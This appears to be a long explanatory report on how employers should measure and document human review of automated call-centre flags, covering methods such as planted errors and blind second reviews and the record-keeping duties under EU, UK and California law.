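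The most direct way to separate a person's judgement from the AI's is to record the person's view before they see the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when someone's first opinion matches the advice, it is impossible to tell whether they relied on it, so only disagreements are informative. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, a measure of how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's.

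Suppose one supervisor initially disagrees with 20 of 100 flags, then changes their mind on 18 after seeing the software's recommendations. Another initially disagrees with 2 and doesn't change their mind on either. Both confirm 98 flags, but the first abandoned 90% of their disagreements and the second none. Changing their mind may have been sensible. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) recorded workers' answers to an image task before and after they saw an AI's recommendation, and many improved on reconsidering. The record should therefore include what changed the supervisor's mind.

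Deciding before seeing the software's output also seems to improve the decision. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which it reduced over-reliance, though *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people like interfaces that require it less. This is harder to arrange with a performance flag, because a supervisor who receives the case already knows that the software objected to something. The call centre could instead show the supervisor the handler's calls by type, next to those of a few colleagues whom the software hadn't flagged, and ask whether anyone's way of working needs attention before revealing the flag. That would be too slow for every flag but reasonable for those that could lead to a warning.

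### 500 flags and five overrides

An employer can't tell from an override count alone how many wrong flags a supervisor confirmed. Suppose a supervisor handles 500 flags, about three months' worth at 40 a week. Fifty are wrong, and the supervisor overrides five. The supervisor has then confirmed 45 wrong flags if all five overrides were correct, or 47 if two were mistaken. At least one in eleven of the 495 confirmed flags is wrong, and each wrong one could contribute to a warning.

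The supervisor agreed with the software 99% of the time. That looks suspicious only because we know from the example how many flags were wrong. In practice, nobody knows that number at first, and an excellent supervisor could have the same agreement rate.

| Supervisor | Wrong flags out of 500 | Overrides | Agreement | Wrong flags caught | Correct flags dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the one in the example, at best | 50 | 5 | 99% | 5 of 50 | none |
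| careful, with better software | 5 | 5 | 99% | 5 of 5 | none |
| careful, with the same software | 50 | 50 | 90% | 50 of 50 | none |
| dismisses every tenth flag unread | 50 | 50 | 90% | about 5 of 50 | about 45 of 450 |

Wagner considers it highly likely that someone who very rarely disagrees with the machine has too little agency. A 99% agreement rate is a good reason to investigate, but treating it as proof would be unfair to a careful supervisor with better software. A supervisor who dismisses every tenth flag unread would pass Wagner's test while confirming about as many wrong flags as the supervisor in the example. A target for overrides would therefore be a bad idea, since anyone can meet it without reading the flags.

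The useful figures are the shares in the last two columns. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, likewise counts "corrective overrides" only in cases where the AI was wrong and "detrimental overrides" only where it was right. To calculate either share, the call centre has to find out, independently of the supervisor, which flags were wrong.

### Planted errors and second reviews

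One way is for the call centre to take old flags that a thorough review found to be wrong, change the handler's number and the dates, and mix them into the supervisor's normal queue. If the supervisor catches 2 out of 20, the true catch rate is probably between 1% and 32%, and if they catch 18, it is probably between 68% and 99%. Twenty planted flags are enough to distinguish a supervisor who approves flags without checking them from a careful one, but not to rank two supervisors who both do reasonably well.

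Wilson and colleagues' experiment included a similar check, in which the fifth résumé in each set came from an unqualified candidate whom the AI never recommended. The researchers counted choosing that candidate as a failed attention check and dropped 345 of the 2,300 trials (15%) for this reason. Participants knew they were in a study and had only a few sets to read.

The errors in planted flags have to resemble those that really occur. If the call centre plants only impossible averages, such as 960 minutes, supervisors may catch all of them and still miss every flag caused by a change in routing. Some planted flags should be correct, or a supervisor who dismisses every flag will get a perfect score. The system must cancel a planted flag before it reaches anyone's personnel file, and the audit trail must record that it was a test.

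The other way is a blind second review, in which a second supervisor gets the call log and the flag policy, but not the first supervisor's decision or reasons, and decides the case afresh. Giving the second supervisor the written reasons and hiding only the result, as described earlier, tests the reasons and not the decision. If the second supervisor reviews 100 of the 495 confirmed flags at random and finds nine that were wrong, the estimate is that about 45 of the 495 were wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 80. At ten minutes each, the 100 reviews take about 17 hours over three months. Mixing in handlers without flags would be better still, because the second supervisor then can't assume that the software objected to everyone on the list, and the review may also find problems that the software missed.

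Worledge and colleagues did roughly this to the Los Angeles court, whose staff had worked without the AI. In a random sample of 92 requests for a default judgment, the court had refused none on the grounds the researchers examined. Research assistants rechecked the files and found six with defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. Most of the court's approvals may well have been right, but its review missed all six. People can clearly rubber-stamp decisions without AI, since the court's attorneys had about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

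Second reviewers also make mistakes. In the Los Angeles study, pairs of assistants agreed in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement, even though they had detailed guidelines and took about 14 minutes per case. The researchers therefore had three people assess each case and used the majority judgment. A call centre could save time by adding a third reviewer only when the first two disagree, but it would then miss errors both made.

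Results for one supervisor may not apply to others. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts used an AI to help them mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. By the study's measure, they typically adopted 46% of what the AI offered, but individuals ranged from 10% to 78%. An average for the whole call centre could hide one supervisor who confirms everything.

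### Measuring reviewers changes what they do

If the software blocks the "confirm" button for two minutes, some supervisors will use the time to answer emails. Time is also weak evidence of quality. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 55 seconds on an item whether they got it right or wrong, although one of the analyses linked more time on the whole task to better accuracy. Time is much better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. Nobody can listen to a 12-minute call in four seconds, and a supervisor who confirms 20 flags in a minute hasn't examined them. However, a short screen time can have an innocent explanation. R. Hale, the supervisor in the longer rationale, spoke to the handler the day before deciding, and the software wouldn't have counted that conversation.

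Employers often ask for reasons only when a supervisor overrides the system, because an override looks like an exception that needs defending. This makes agreeing easier. Beck and colleagues tested a similar burden by requiring half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. Their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others), because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. But a call centre shouldn't weigh the two mistakes equally, because wrongly dismissing a flag may delay some coaching, while wrongly confirming one may lead to a warning.

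Confirming a flag on the form should therefore take as much effort as dismissing one. A supervisor who confirms a flag would have to explain how the policy applied, as Hale did when dismissing one. Some of these explanations will be boilerplate, which the comparisons described earlier can help to find. Planted flags have a similar drawback, since supervisors who fear for their ratings may focus on spotting the tests. It is probably best to tell them that tests exist, and to respond to the first poor results by looking for causes such as workload or a confusing screen before blaming anyone.

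A detailed record of one person's review can also make that person look responsible for everything. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title term for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. That person protects the system, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash.

Elish's main examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators had made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers reported the accident as human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them. The plant's managers had also known about trouble with a clogged pipe for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish doesn't deny that the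 operators made mistakes, but she argues that an account that covers only them leaves out the people who designed the controls and set the conditions of work.

The supervisor who confirmed 45 wrong flags is in a similar position, because somebody else changed the routing, kept the 9.0-minute limit, chose what the screen displays and assigned 40 flags a week. Each confirmation record should therefore link to the approvals of the limit and the routing policy. It also needs a field where a supervisor can write "I followed the policy, but I think the limit is wrong for this group", and that note should go to the operations manager, who can change the limit.

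## What records does the law require in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

No European law imposes a general duty on employers to write a decision record like R. Hale's. A few rules require particular records, such as automatic logs. Many more require an employer to inform, explain or reconsider, which is hardly possible without records. The strictest rules for AI don't apply until the end of 2027.

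| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act: ban on inferring workers' emotions | 2 February 2025 |
| UK rules on automated decisions | 5 February 2026 |
| Spain: written notice about algorithms at work | 5 October 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive | national laws, due by 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act: logs, log retention and notice to workers for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |

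### Which of the four decisions are high-risk?

The AI Act puts most of its duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and point 4(b) deals with managing people at work. It covers AI systems intended for:

- decisions about the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination
- allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics
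- monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour

An employer first has to check whether its software is an AI system. Under the AI Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a recital excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. In the handling-time case, the software calculates an average and compares it with 9.0, so it probably isn't an AI system, and the Act wouldn't apply to the flag. A model that had learned from past calls which handlers count as outliers would be high-risk, even though the handler could get the same warning. Aloisi and De Stefano count this among the gaps in the Act, and it is a large one for call centres, where fixed limits are common.

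A plain staffing forecast may fall outside point 4(b), even if a sophisticated model produces it, because predicting 100 calls for half past ten on Monday doesn't evaluate anyone or give anyone a task. Choosing who works then is different, and Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace* reports that the European Commission's draft guidance of 19 May 2026 treats shift-scheduling algorithms as presumptively high-risk.

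Vendors often sell the forecast and the scheduler as one package. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), several AI systems count as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A preparatory function can stay exempt if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into outputs that do this. A forecast that a planner reads on a separate screen would probably stay exempt, but one that automatically determines who loses a Friday shift might not.

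Predictive routing closely fits the wording of point 4(b), because it scores handlers on their past calls and allocates work by those scores. A fixed table that sends Polish-speaking callers to Polish-speaking handlers is probably not AI, because people wrote the rule. A learned model that used only recorded skills would be a harder case, because it is arguable whether speaking Polish is a "personal characteristic" under the Act.

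AI-generated performance flags are the clearest case. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* lists assessing performance and monitoring behaviour among the uses the draft places under point 4(b), along with allocating work and determining pay.

Whether an escalation system is high-risk depends on what it assesses. A system that recommends referring a worker's case to higher management is high-risk under point 4(b) because it evaluates that worker. Point 4(b) doesn't apply to a chatbot that hands over a call because it can't answer the question, since it isn't managing a worker. But if the software hands over the call because it detected anger in the caller's voice, it is probably high-risk under point 1(c) of the same annex, which covers emotion recognition.

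### Neither a supervisor nor a label changes the category

A vendor can exempt a system on the list if it poses no significant risk and its task is, for example, narrow or preparatory. Systems used for profiling can't be exempted. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that a substantial proportion of AI uses in human resources don't qualify for the exemption.

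In the European Commission's view, adding a supervisor doesn't affect whether a listed use is high-risk either, because human involvement can't change a system's intended purpose. At most, it can help to show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. Under the GDPR, by contrast, having a human make the decision can take it outside the rules on automated decisions altogether. An AI flag that Hale carefully reviews may therefore fall outside those GDPR rules and still come from a high-risk system.

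The vendor's stated purpose decides the category, so an employer can change the category by using the tool for something else. For example, a vendor may sell a tool that summarises calls for customer records and state that it isn't meant for evaluating staff. If a call centre starts using the summaries to issue warnings to staff, it has changed the purpose. Under Article 25 it may then become the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that the vendor would otherwise have had. A decision record that cites such a summary would be good evidence of the change.

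### Logs, notice and explanations

The AI Act originally required most high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, citing late standards, late guidance and slow national authorities. Without the delay, vendors would have had to build logs before the European logging standard was finished.

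From that date, Article 12 will require every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation in the workplace. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. These include the period of each use and the people who verified a match. For a performance flag, the vendor has to work out what is appropriate to record.

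Article 12 therefore requires an event log, but it doesn't require anyone to record why a supervisor confirmed a flag, which alternatives they rejected or whom they spoke to. A vendor could comply fully with a log that records the supervisor's decision only as "confirm".

Providers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Article 19). Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system. An employer that uses hosted software may control few of these logs, so its contract should entitle it to copies. Six months may also be too short. If a handler is flagged in October and dismissed the following June, partly because of that flag, the employer may have lawfully deleted the log by then.

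A call-scoring product may rely on another company's language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank to examine this arrangement in hiring software. The company that builds the high-risk product is responsible for compliance, but it may be unable to get the technical evidence it needs from the model's developer. The employer using the product may then struggle to oversee it. The same problems would arise with call scoring.

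Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. Employers must separately inform people if such a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. The notice concerns the use of the system, so it doesn't have to accompany every flag. The Act doesn't expressly require employers to keep a copy of the notice, but without one they would find it hard to prove they gave it.

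Article 86 comes closest to requiring a rationale. A person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a supervisor made the decision, but only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. "The model gave her a score of 38" would explain part of the system's role. The call centre would also have to explain the main elements of a decision to issue a warning, including how the supervisor used the score and what other factors the supervisor considered.

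It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Omnibus did not postpone its chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, and the classification rules don't apply until December 2027. A worker who asked for an explanation under Article 86 today would probably face a dispute over the start date, so the GDPR is the safer basis for now.

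Existing systems may be exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to a recital in the Omnibus, the relevant date is that of the first unit of a given type and model, so a call centre that buys an older product in 2028 may also be exempt. Changing a routing weight is unlikely to count as a significant change, but replacing the model that produces the call scores might. Anyone relying on this exemption will need a record of changes to show that it still applies.

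### The ban on inferring workers' emotions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The Omnibus didn't postpone this ban, which applies to old systems as well as new ones.

The definition of emotion recognition in Osborne Clarke's text requires biometric data, which is data about someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices apply this definition to call centres. Tracking employees' anger from their voices is prohibited, but tracking customers' anger, for example to help staff deal with angry callers, isn't. The guidelines also allow employees to be tracked for training, provided that the results don't reach human resources or affect the employee's assessment or promotion.

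The ban probably doesn't cover sentiment software that works only on a transcript, because such software doesn't use biometric data. A dashboard label such as "Sentiment: negative" may come from the words in a transcript or from the handler's tone of voice, and only the analysis of tone is likely to break the law. An employer should therefore record which input the software uses and whose voice it analyses. On a single-channel recording, a score meant for the caller could easily include the handler's voice.

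If a call centre finds a banned score in an old personnel file, a good rationale won't justify a decision that relied on the score. The supervisor would have to decide again without it.

### Accountability under the GDPR

The GDPR covers the flag in the handling-time case even if the AI Act doesn't, because an average linked to a named handler is personal data. Its accountability principle requires employers to be able to demonstrate that they handle such data lawfully, fairly and accurately. The law doesn't specify what form the proof must take. If the employer says that Hale decided and the software only assisted, for example, it needs evidence of what Hale did.

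Two of the GDPR's articles expressly require documents. Article 30 requires a register of processing activities, which describes the purposes, the kinds of data, the recipients and, where possible, the planned deletion periods. Small organisations are exempt, but not for regular processing such as monitoring staff. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing, including systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects. Both documents describe a system, so a reviewer couldn't learn from them why one handler got a warning in November.

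She can use her right of access to ask for a copy of her personal data, and the employer normally has a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. The copy should include the log of her calls and the flag. It probably includes the supervisor's reasons as well, since the Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. But the right covers only data that exist, so if the supervisor wrote only "AHT above threshold, flag confirmed", she will get no fuller explanation.

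### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer may take them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the worker's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the worker can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A warning falls somewhere between dismissal, which is clearly significant, and the routing of a single call, which clearly isn't. Whether a warning is significant enough depends largely on whether it affects pay or counts towards dismissal.

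In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal human check. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a bank then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court was concerned that otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation and the bank wouldn't have the information to give one.

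The ruling could matter where a supervisor confirms 495 of 500 flags. If nearly every flag leads to a warning with serious consequences, a worker could argue that the software's flag was the decision, even though the supervisor clicked to confirm it. The argument isn't certain to succeed, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a call centre usually runs the software and employs the supervisor. The employer's best answer would be results from tests with planted errors and from blind second reviews.

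A worker subject to such an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The Court held that the company that assessed her credit must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

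The words "actually applied" matter most for record-keeping, because a general description of the current software can't satisfy them if the version, weights or inputs have changed since the decision. An employer needs the settings from the day of the decision, although no provision of the GDPR requires a log of them. The Court's suggestion of explaining whether different data would have changed the result has the same weakness as any counterfactual explanation, since someone has to choose which data to vary.

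Employers and vendors often object that such details are trade secrets. The Court held that this objection doesn't justify an automatic refusal. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the worker may see. The vendor's contract must therefore allow the employer to disclose that information to the authority or court.

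A separate Digital Omnibus proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU, according to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). The version first proposed in November 2025 would let organisations refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. An employer could try to use that to refuse a handler who wants her call log to dispute a warning. Turki notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

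### Written reasons for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive goes further than the GDPR or the AI Act, but it covers only digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. It does not cover an ordinary call centre with employees on a rota, but it could well cover a company that distributes calls through an app to freelancers at home, and most of its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people too. The software need not use AI, so software that applies a fixed limit is covered if it supports decisions that significantly affect people's work.

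Platforms must give workers a written document about their automated monitoring and decision systems by the first working day, before relevant changes, and on request. The document must explain the kinds of data, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for decisions such as suspending an account or refusing payment. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate, with the participation of workers' representatives, how individual decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment.

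For individual decisions, the directive sets deadlines.

| Situation | What the platform must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| any decision that an automated system took or supported | explain it on request, orally or in writing, and provide a contact person | without undue delay |
| restriction, suspension or termination of an account, refusal of payment, or a decision of similar effect | give written reasons | at the latest on the day it takes effect |
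| worker asks for a review | send a precise and substantiated written reply | two weeks |
| decision infringed the worker's rights | correct it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible | two weeks |

A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account or contract, and the people who oversee the system are protected from dismissal or discipline for overriding it.

The deadline for written reasons is the closest these laws come to the rule in *Chenery*. A platform that waits until a courier complains to look for its reasons has already missed the deadline. The two-week reply is also hard to write without records, because it must address the facts of one person's case, and the contact person must be able to discuss those facts.

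A directive takes effect through national laws, which countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass. Where a country is late, a worker generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private platform, but national courts must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. A platform that operates in several countries therefore has to check the law in each one, and using the directive's deadlines everywhere would probably be simpler than keeping several procedures.

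### Spain, and what may come next

The AI Act lets countries protect workers more strongly, and Spain has extended duties of this kind to ordinary employers. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) draws on a legal briefing to describe Royal Decree 723/2026. The decree has been in force since 5 October 2026 and generally covers employment relationships longer than four weeks. Employers must tell each worker in writing that algorithmic or automated decision systems exist. If those systems feed into decisions on hours, tasks, pay, promotion, place of work or dismissal, the employer must also explain the criteria and operating rules.

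Employers must give new employees the information before they start work. Existing employees can request it, and the employer then has 30 working days to provide it. A reference to the law or a collective agreement isn't enough for this item. The employer also has an express duty to keep proof that it sent the information or that the worker received it.

In the handling-time case, the decree would have required a Spanish call centre to disclose the 9.0-minute limit, because it isn't restricted to AI. Employers must also communicate relevant changes by the day they take effect. The routing policy that tripled the handler's share of disputes is arguably such a change, in which case she would have been told about it by 1 October, a month before the flag. But the duty concerns the rules of the system, so it wouldn't entitle her to Hale's reasons.

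The Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano reported on 30 November 2026 that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped for adoption in early December. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to cover all sectors and technologies, give workers independent human review, and keep employers responsible for software they buy from vendors.

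Only leaked drafts of the proposal were public in early December. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal was due on 15 December and that Politico had seen three undated drafts, only two of which contained safety exemptions. The drafts would ban using AI on workers' brain data to assess their cognitive abilities, and one would require governments to ensure that algorithmic management is proportionate. *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (Euronews, 2026) describes a leaked draft that would stop algorithms from dismissing workers and let unions request reviews of flawed systems.

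None of this is law, and the text may change before the Commission adopts it as a proposal. The Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to negotiate it. An employer shouldn't design its records around a leaked clause. But a ban on dismissal by algorithm would make evidence of a real human decision more valuable, and that evidence is already useful under the GDPR.

### The United Kingdom

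Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including its rules on accountability, impact assessments and the right of access. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions from 5 February 2026. An employer no longer needs one of the three grounds in Article 22 to let software alone make a significant decision, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The employer must instead provide safeguards by informing workers about such decisions and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

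The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. In judging whether involvement is meaningful, an employer must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A supervisor who clicks "confirm" without looking at the calls would probably not count as meaningfully involved. The government can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. Until it does, an employer who wants its decisions to fall outside the rules on solely automated decisions needs evidence of what the supervisor saw, checked and could change. British courts may take *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* into account but don't have to follow them.

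In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the ICO tells employers to inform staff about the nature, extent and reasons for monitoring, and to carry out an impact assessment where the risk is high. ICO guidance isn't law, but an employer that departs from it should be ready to explain why.

The 2025 Act also changed how workers get access to the records. An employer answering an access request has to make only a reasonable and proportionate search. Links between records therefore matter more for the handler, because an employer could plausibly argue that searching five unconnected systems for one flag is disproportionate. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also had to give people a way to complain about the use of their data, acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and tell the person the outcome. After a dismissal, older employment law lets employees with enough service ask for written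 reasons, which the employer must give within 14 days, whether or not it used software.

The EU's AI Act can still apply to a British call centre, because it covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. If managers in Dublin use AI scores to evaluate handlers in Leeds, the centre would probably have to comply with the Act.

### The four decisions compared

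In the table, R marks a duty to make or keep a record. N marks a duty that doesn't mention records but that an employer can't reliably meet without them. The AI Act's duties on logs start on 2 December 2027, subject to the exception for older systems. The table leaves out duties that concern a system as a whole, such as the GDPR's register and Spain's proof of delivery.

| Decision | Log | Give reasons | Offer review | Retain |
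|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | plain forecast: no specific duty; AI shift scheduling: R (AI Act) | N if an AI-made rota significantly harms a worker (Article 86) | N if software alone sets a rota with significant effects (GDPR, UK) | R for AI scheduling logs, six months |
| Routing | fixed skill rules: no specific duty; predictive routing: R (AI Act) | one call: usually none; platform workers: N, explanation on request | one call: usually none; platform workers: R, written reply in two weeks | R for predictive routing logs, six months |
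| Performance flag | fixed limit: no specific duty; AI flag: R (AI Act) | N if the effects are significant (Article 86 for AI, GDPR for solely automated decisions); platforms: R for suspension or refused pay | N if solely automated with significant effects (GDPR, UK); platforms: R, written reply in two weeks | R for AI logs, six months |
| Escalation | call: R if AI infers the caller's emotion from voice; worker's case: as for a flag | call: usually none; worker's case: as for a flag | call: usually none; worker's case: as for a flag | R for logs of high-risk AI, six months |

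## What records does the law require in the United States?

No single federal statute governs records of AI-assisted decisions at work. There is also no general duty to write a rationale, because most private employers can dismiss a worker without giving a reason unless a contract or a particular law provides otherwise. The requirements come from old federal rules on keeping personnel records and a growing number of state laws on automated decisions, of which California's are the most detailed.

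### Federal personnel records

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, requires private employers with at least 15 employees to keep any personnel record they make for one year. The year runs from the date of the record or of the decision it concerns, whichever is later. An employer that dismisses someone must keep that person's records for a year after the dismissal. If a worker files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case is over.

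These rules require employers to keep records but not to create them. If the supervisor wrote only "AHT above threshold, flag confirmed", the employer has to keep that note. The log of the handler's calls is less clearly protected, because it isn't obviously a personnel record until she files a charge. She has 180 days to file, or 300 in most states, and a call centre that deletes its logs after 90 days may have deleted the relevant ones by then.

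Federal wage law also requires employers to keep payroll records for three years, and time cards and work schedules for two. It therefore covers the published schedule but not the forecast used to make it.

### SB 947: sole and primary reliance

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The legislature cut the bill several times, and many summaries describe older versions. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the chaptered text, which is the version filed as law.

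The act covers public and private employers of any size. Its main duties concern decisions to discipline or dismiss an employee, and they depend on how far the employer relied on an automated decision system:

- An employer may not rely solely on the system.
- If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision.
- If the output was a lesser factor, neither duty applies.

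The text defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". A warning that the software sends by itself clearly involves sole reliance. An annual review that weighs a call score against complaints, attendance and a conversation probably involves neither sole nor primary reliance. A supervisor who clicks "confirm" without opening anything is harder to classify, but it would be difficult to argue that the supervisor added anything to the software's output.

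It is also unclear whether the flag in the handling-time case comes from an automated decision system. The act's definition includes processes derived from "data analytics" that produce a score, classification or recommendation. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's note for employers, says the definition isn't limited to tools marketed as AI. But the act excludes calculators, and an employer could argue that comparing 9.6 with 9.0 is mere calculation. That argument would be much weaker if a trained model had produced the flag.

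### What counts as corroboration?

The human reviewer can use the data behind the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". The act's examples are managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews, which may include online customer reviews. The act lists these only as options, although CDF Labor Law writes as if a manager had to go through all of them.

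A supervisor could therefore open the call log, see that the handler's calls did average 9.6 minutes, and treat the decision as corroborated. That would confirm the average without testing whether she was working slowly. The June version of the bill was stricter because it required an independent investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that version, *SB 947* (2026).

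A second, stronger safeguard applies if the employer can't corroborate the output, or if the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". The employer then may not use it to discipline or dismiss anyone. The handler's average was accurate, but a supervisor who knew about the change in routing would have to conclude that it was misleading as a measure of how she worked. The employer could then not use the flag to support a warning. However, the safeguard does little if the reviewer never looks at the routing policy.

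### Notice, data and proof

An employer that relied primarily on the system must give the employee a written notice when it tells them of the decision. The notice must be a separate document in plain language, and it must state:

- that the employer relied primarily on an automated decision system
- that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output
- whom the employee can contact about the decision and about the right to a description of their data
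- that the employer may not retaliate against them for using their rights

The employer doesn't have to include the average, the limit or the supervisor's reasons. Hale wrote the short notice to dismiss a flag, but it gives the handler far more of what she would need to check the decision.

The employee can also request a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used, but the act sets no deadline for providing it. Earlier versions would have entitled workers to a copy of the latest 12 months of data, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The June version would also have required the employer to disclose the system's specific output, any corroborating information, the name of the vendor and any completed impact assessment. A description could still be useful to the handler if it broke her calls down by type, but she couldn't recalculate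 anything if it said only that the system used "call duration data for October".

SB 947 imposes no record-keeping duty of its own. An employer doesn't have to write down what the reviewer examined or keep a copy of the notice for any set period. But in a case about reliance or corroboration, once somebody has shown that the employer used an automated decision system to make a disciplinary decision, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, which must demonstrate that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the act. A log entry that reads "confirm" would be poor evidence of either, and CDF Labor Law advises employers to document the review.

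The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate violations, issue citations and go to court, and public prosecutors can also enforce the act. The penalty is $500 per violation. If each warning without a notice counts as one violation, 100 of them would cost $50,000, which a large call centre could easily afford. Punitive damages or an order to change its practices may worry it more. Workers can complain to the commissioner, but the legislature removed a clause that would have let them sue for damages themselves. The act also exempts some aviation and defence work, and workers whose union contract expressly waives it and protects them from algorithmic management.

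### Where California does require records

The California Civil Rights Council writes the state's regulations on employment discrimination. Its rules on automated decisions, which took effect on 1 October 2025, require employers with five or more employees to keep personnel records and "automated-decision system data" for four years from the date of the record or of the personnel decision, whichever is later. These data include what the system used and produced about individual employees, and any data used to customise the system for that employer.

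The council defines an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes, or helps people to make, a decision about an employment benefit. This probably covers a fixed limit. For a confirmed flag, a cautious employer would keep the average, the calls behind it, the 9.0-minute limit and the supervisor's confirmation. Any written reasons count as personnel records and have the same four-year period, but the rules don't oblige the supervisor to write them. The regulations also treat an employer's agents as employers, so some vendors may have duties of their own. (A federal court has let a similar theory proceed in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software.)

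The California Privacy Protection Agency has separate rules on automated decision-making technology. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that they start to apply on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new act. They bind only businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, which are mostly larger companies, and they apply only when technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. An employer can avoid them by having a person who:

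- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The test covers what the reviewer knows and does, as well as their formal power. An employer that wants to rely on it will need evidence of all three, although the rules don't prescribe a form for recording it.

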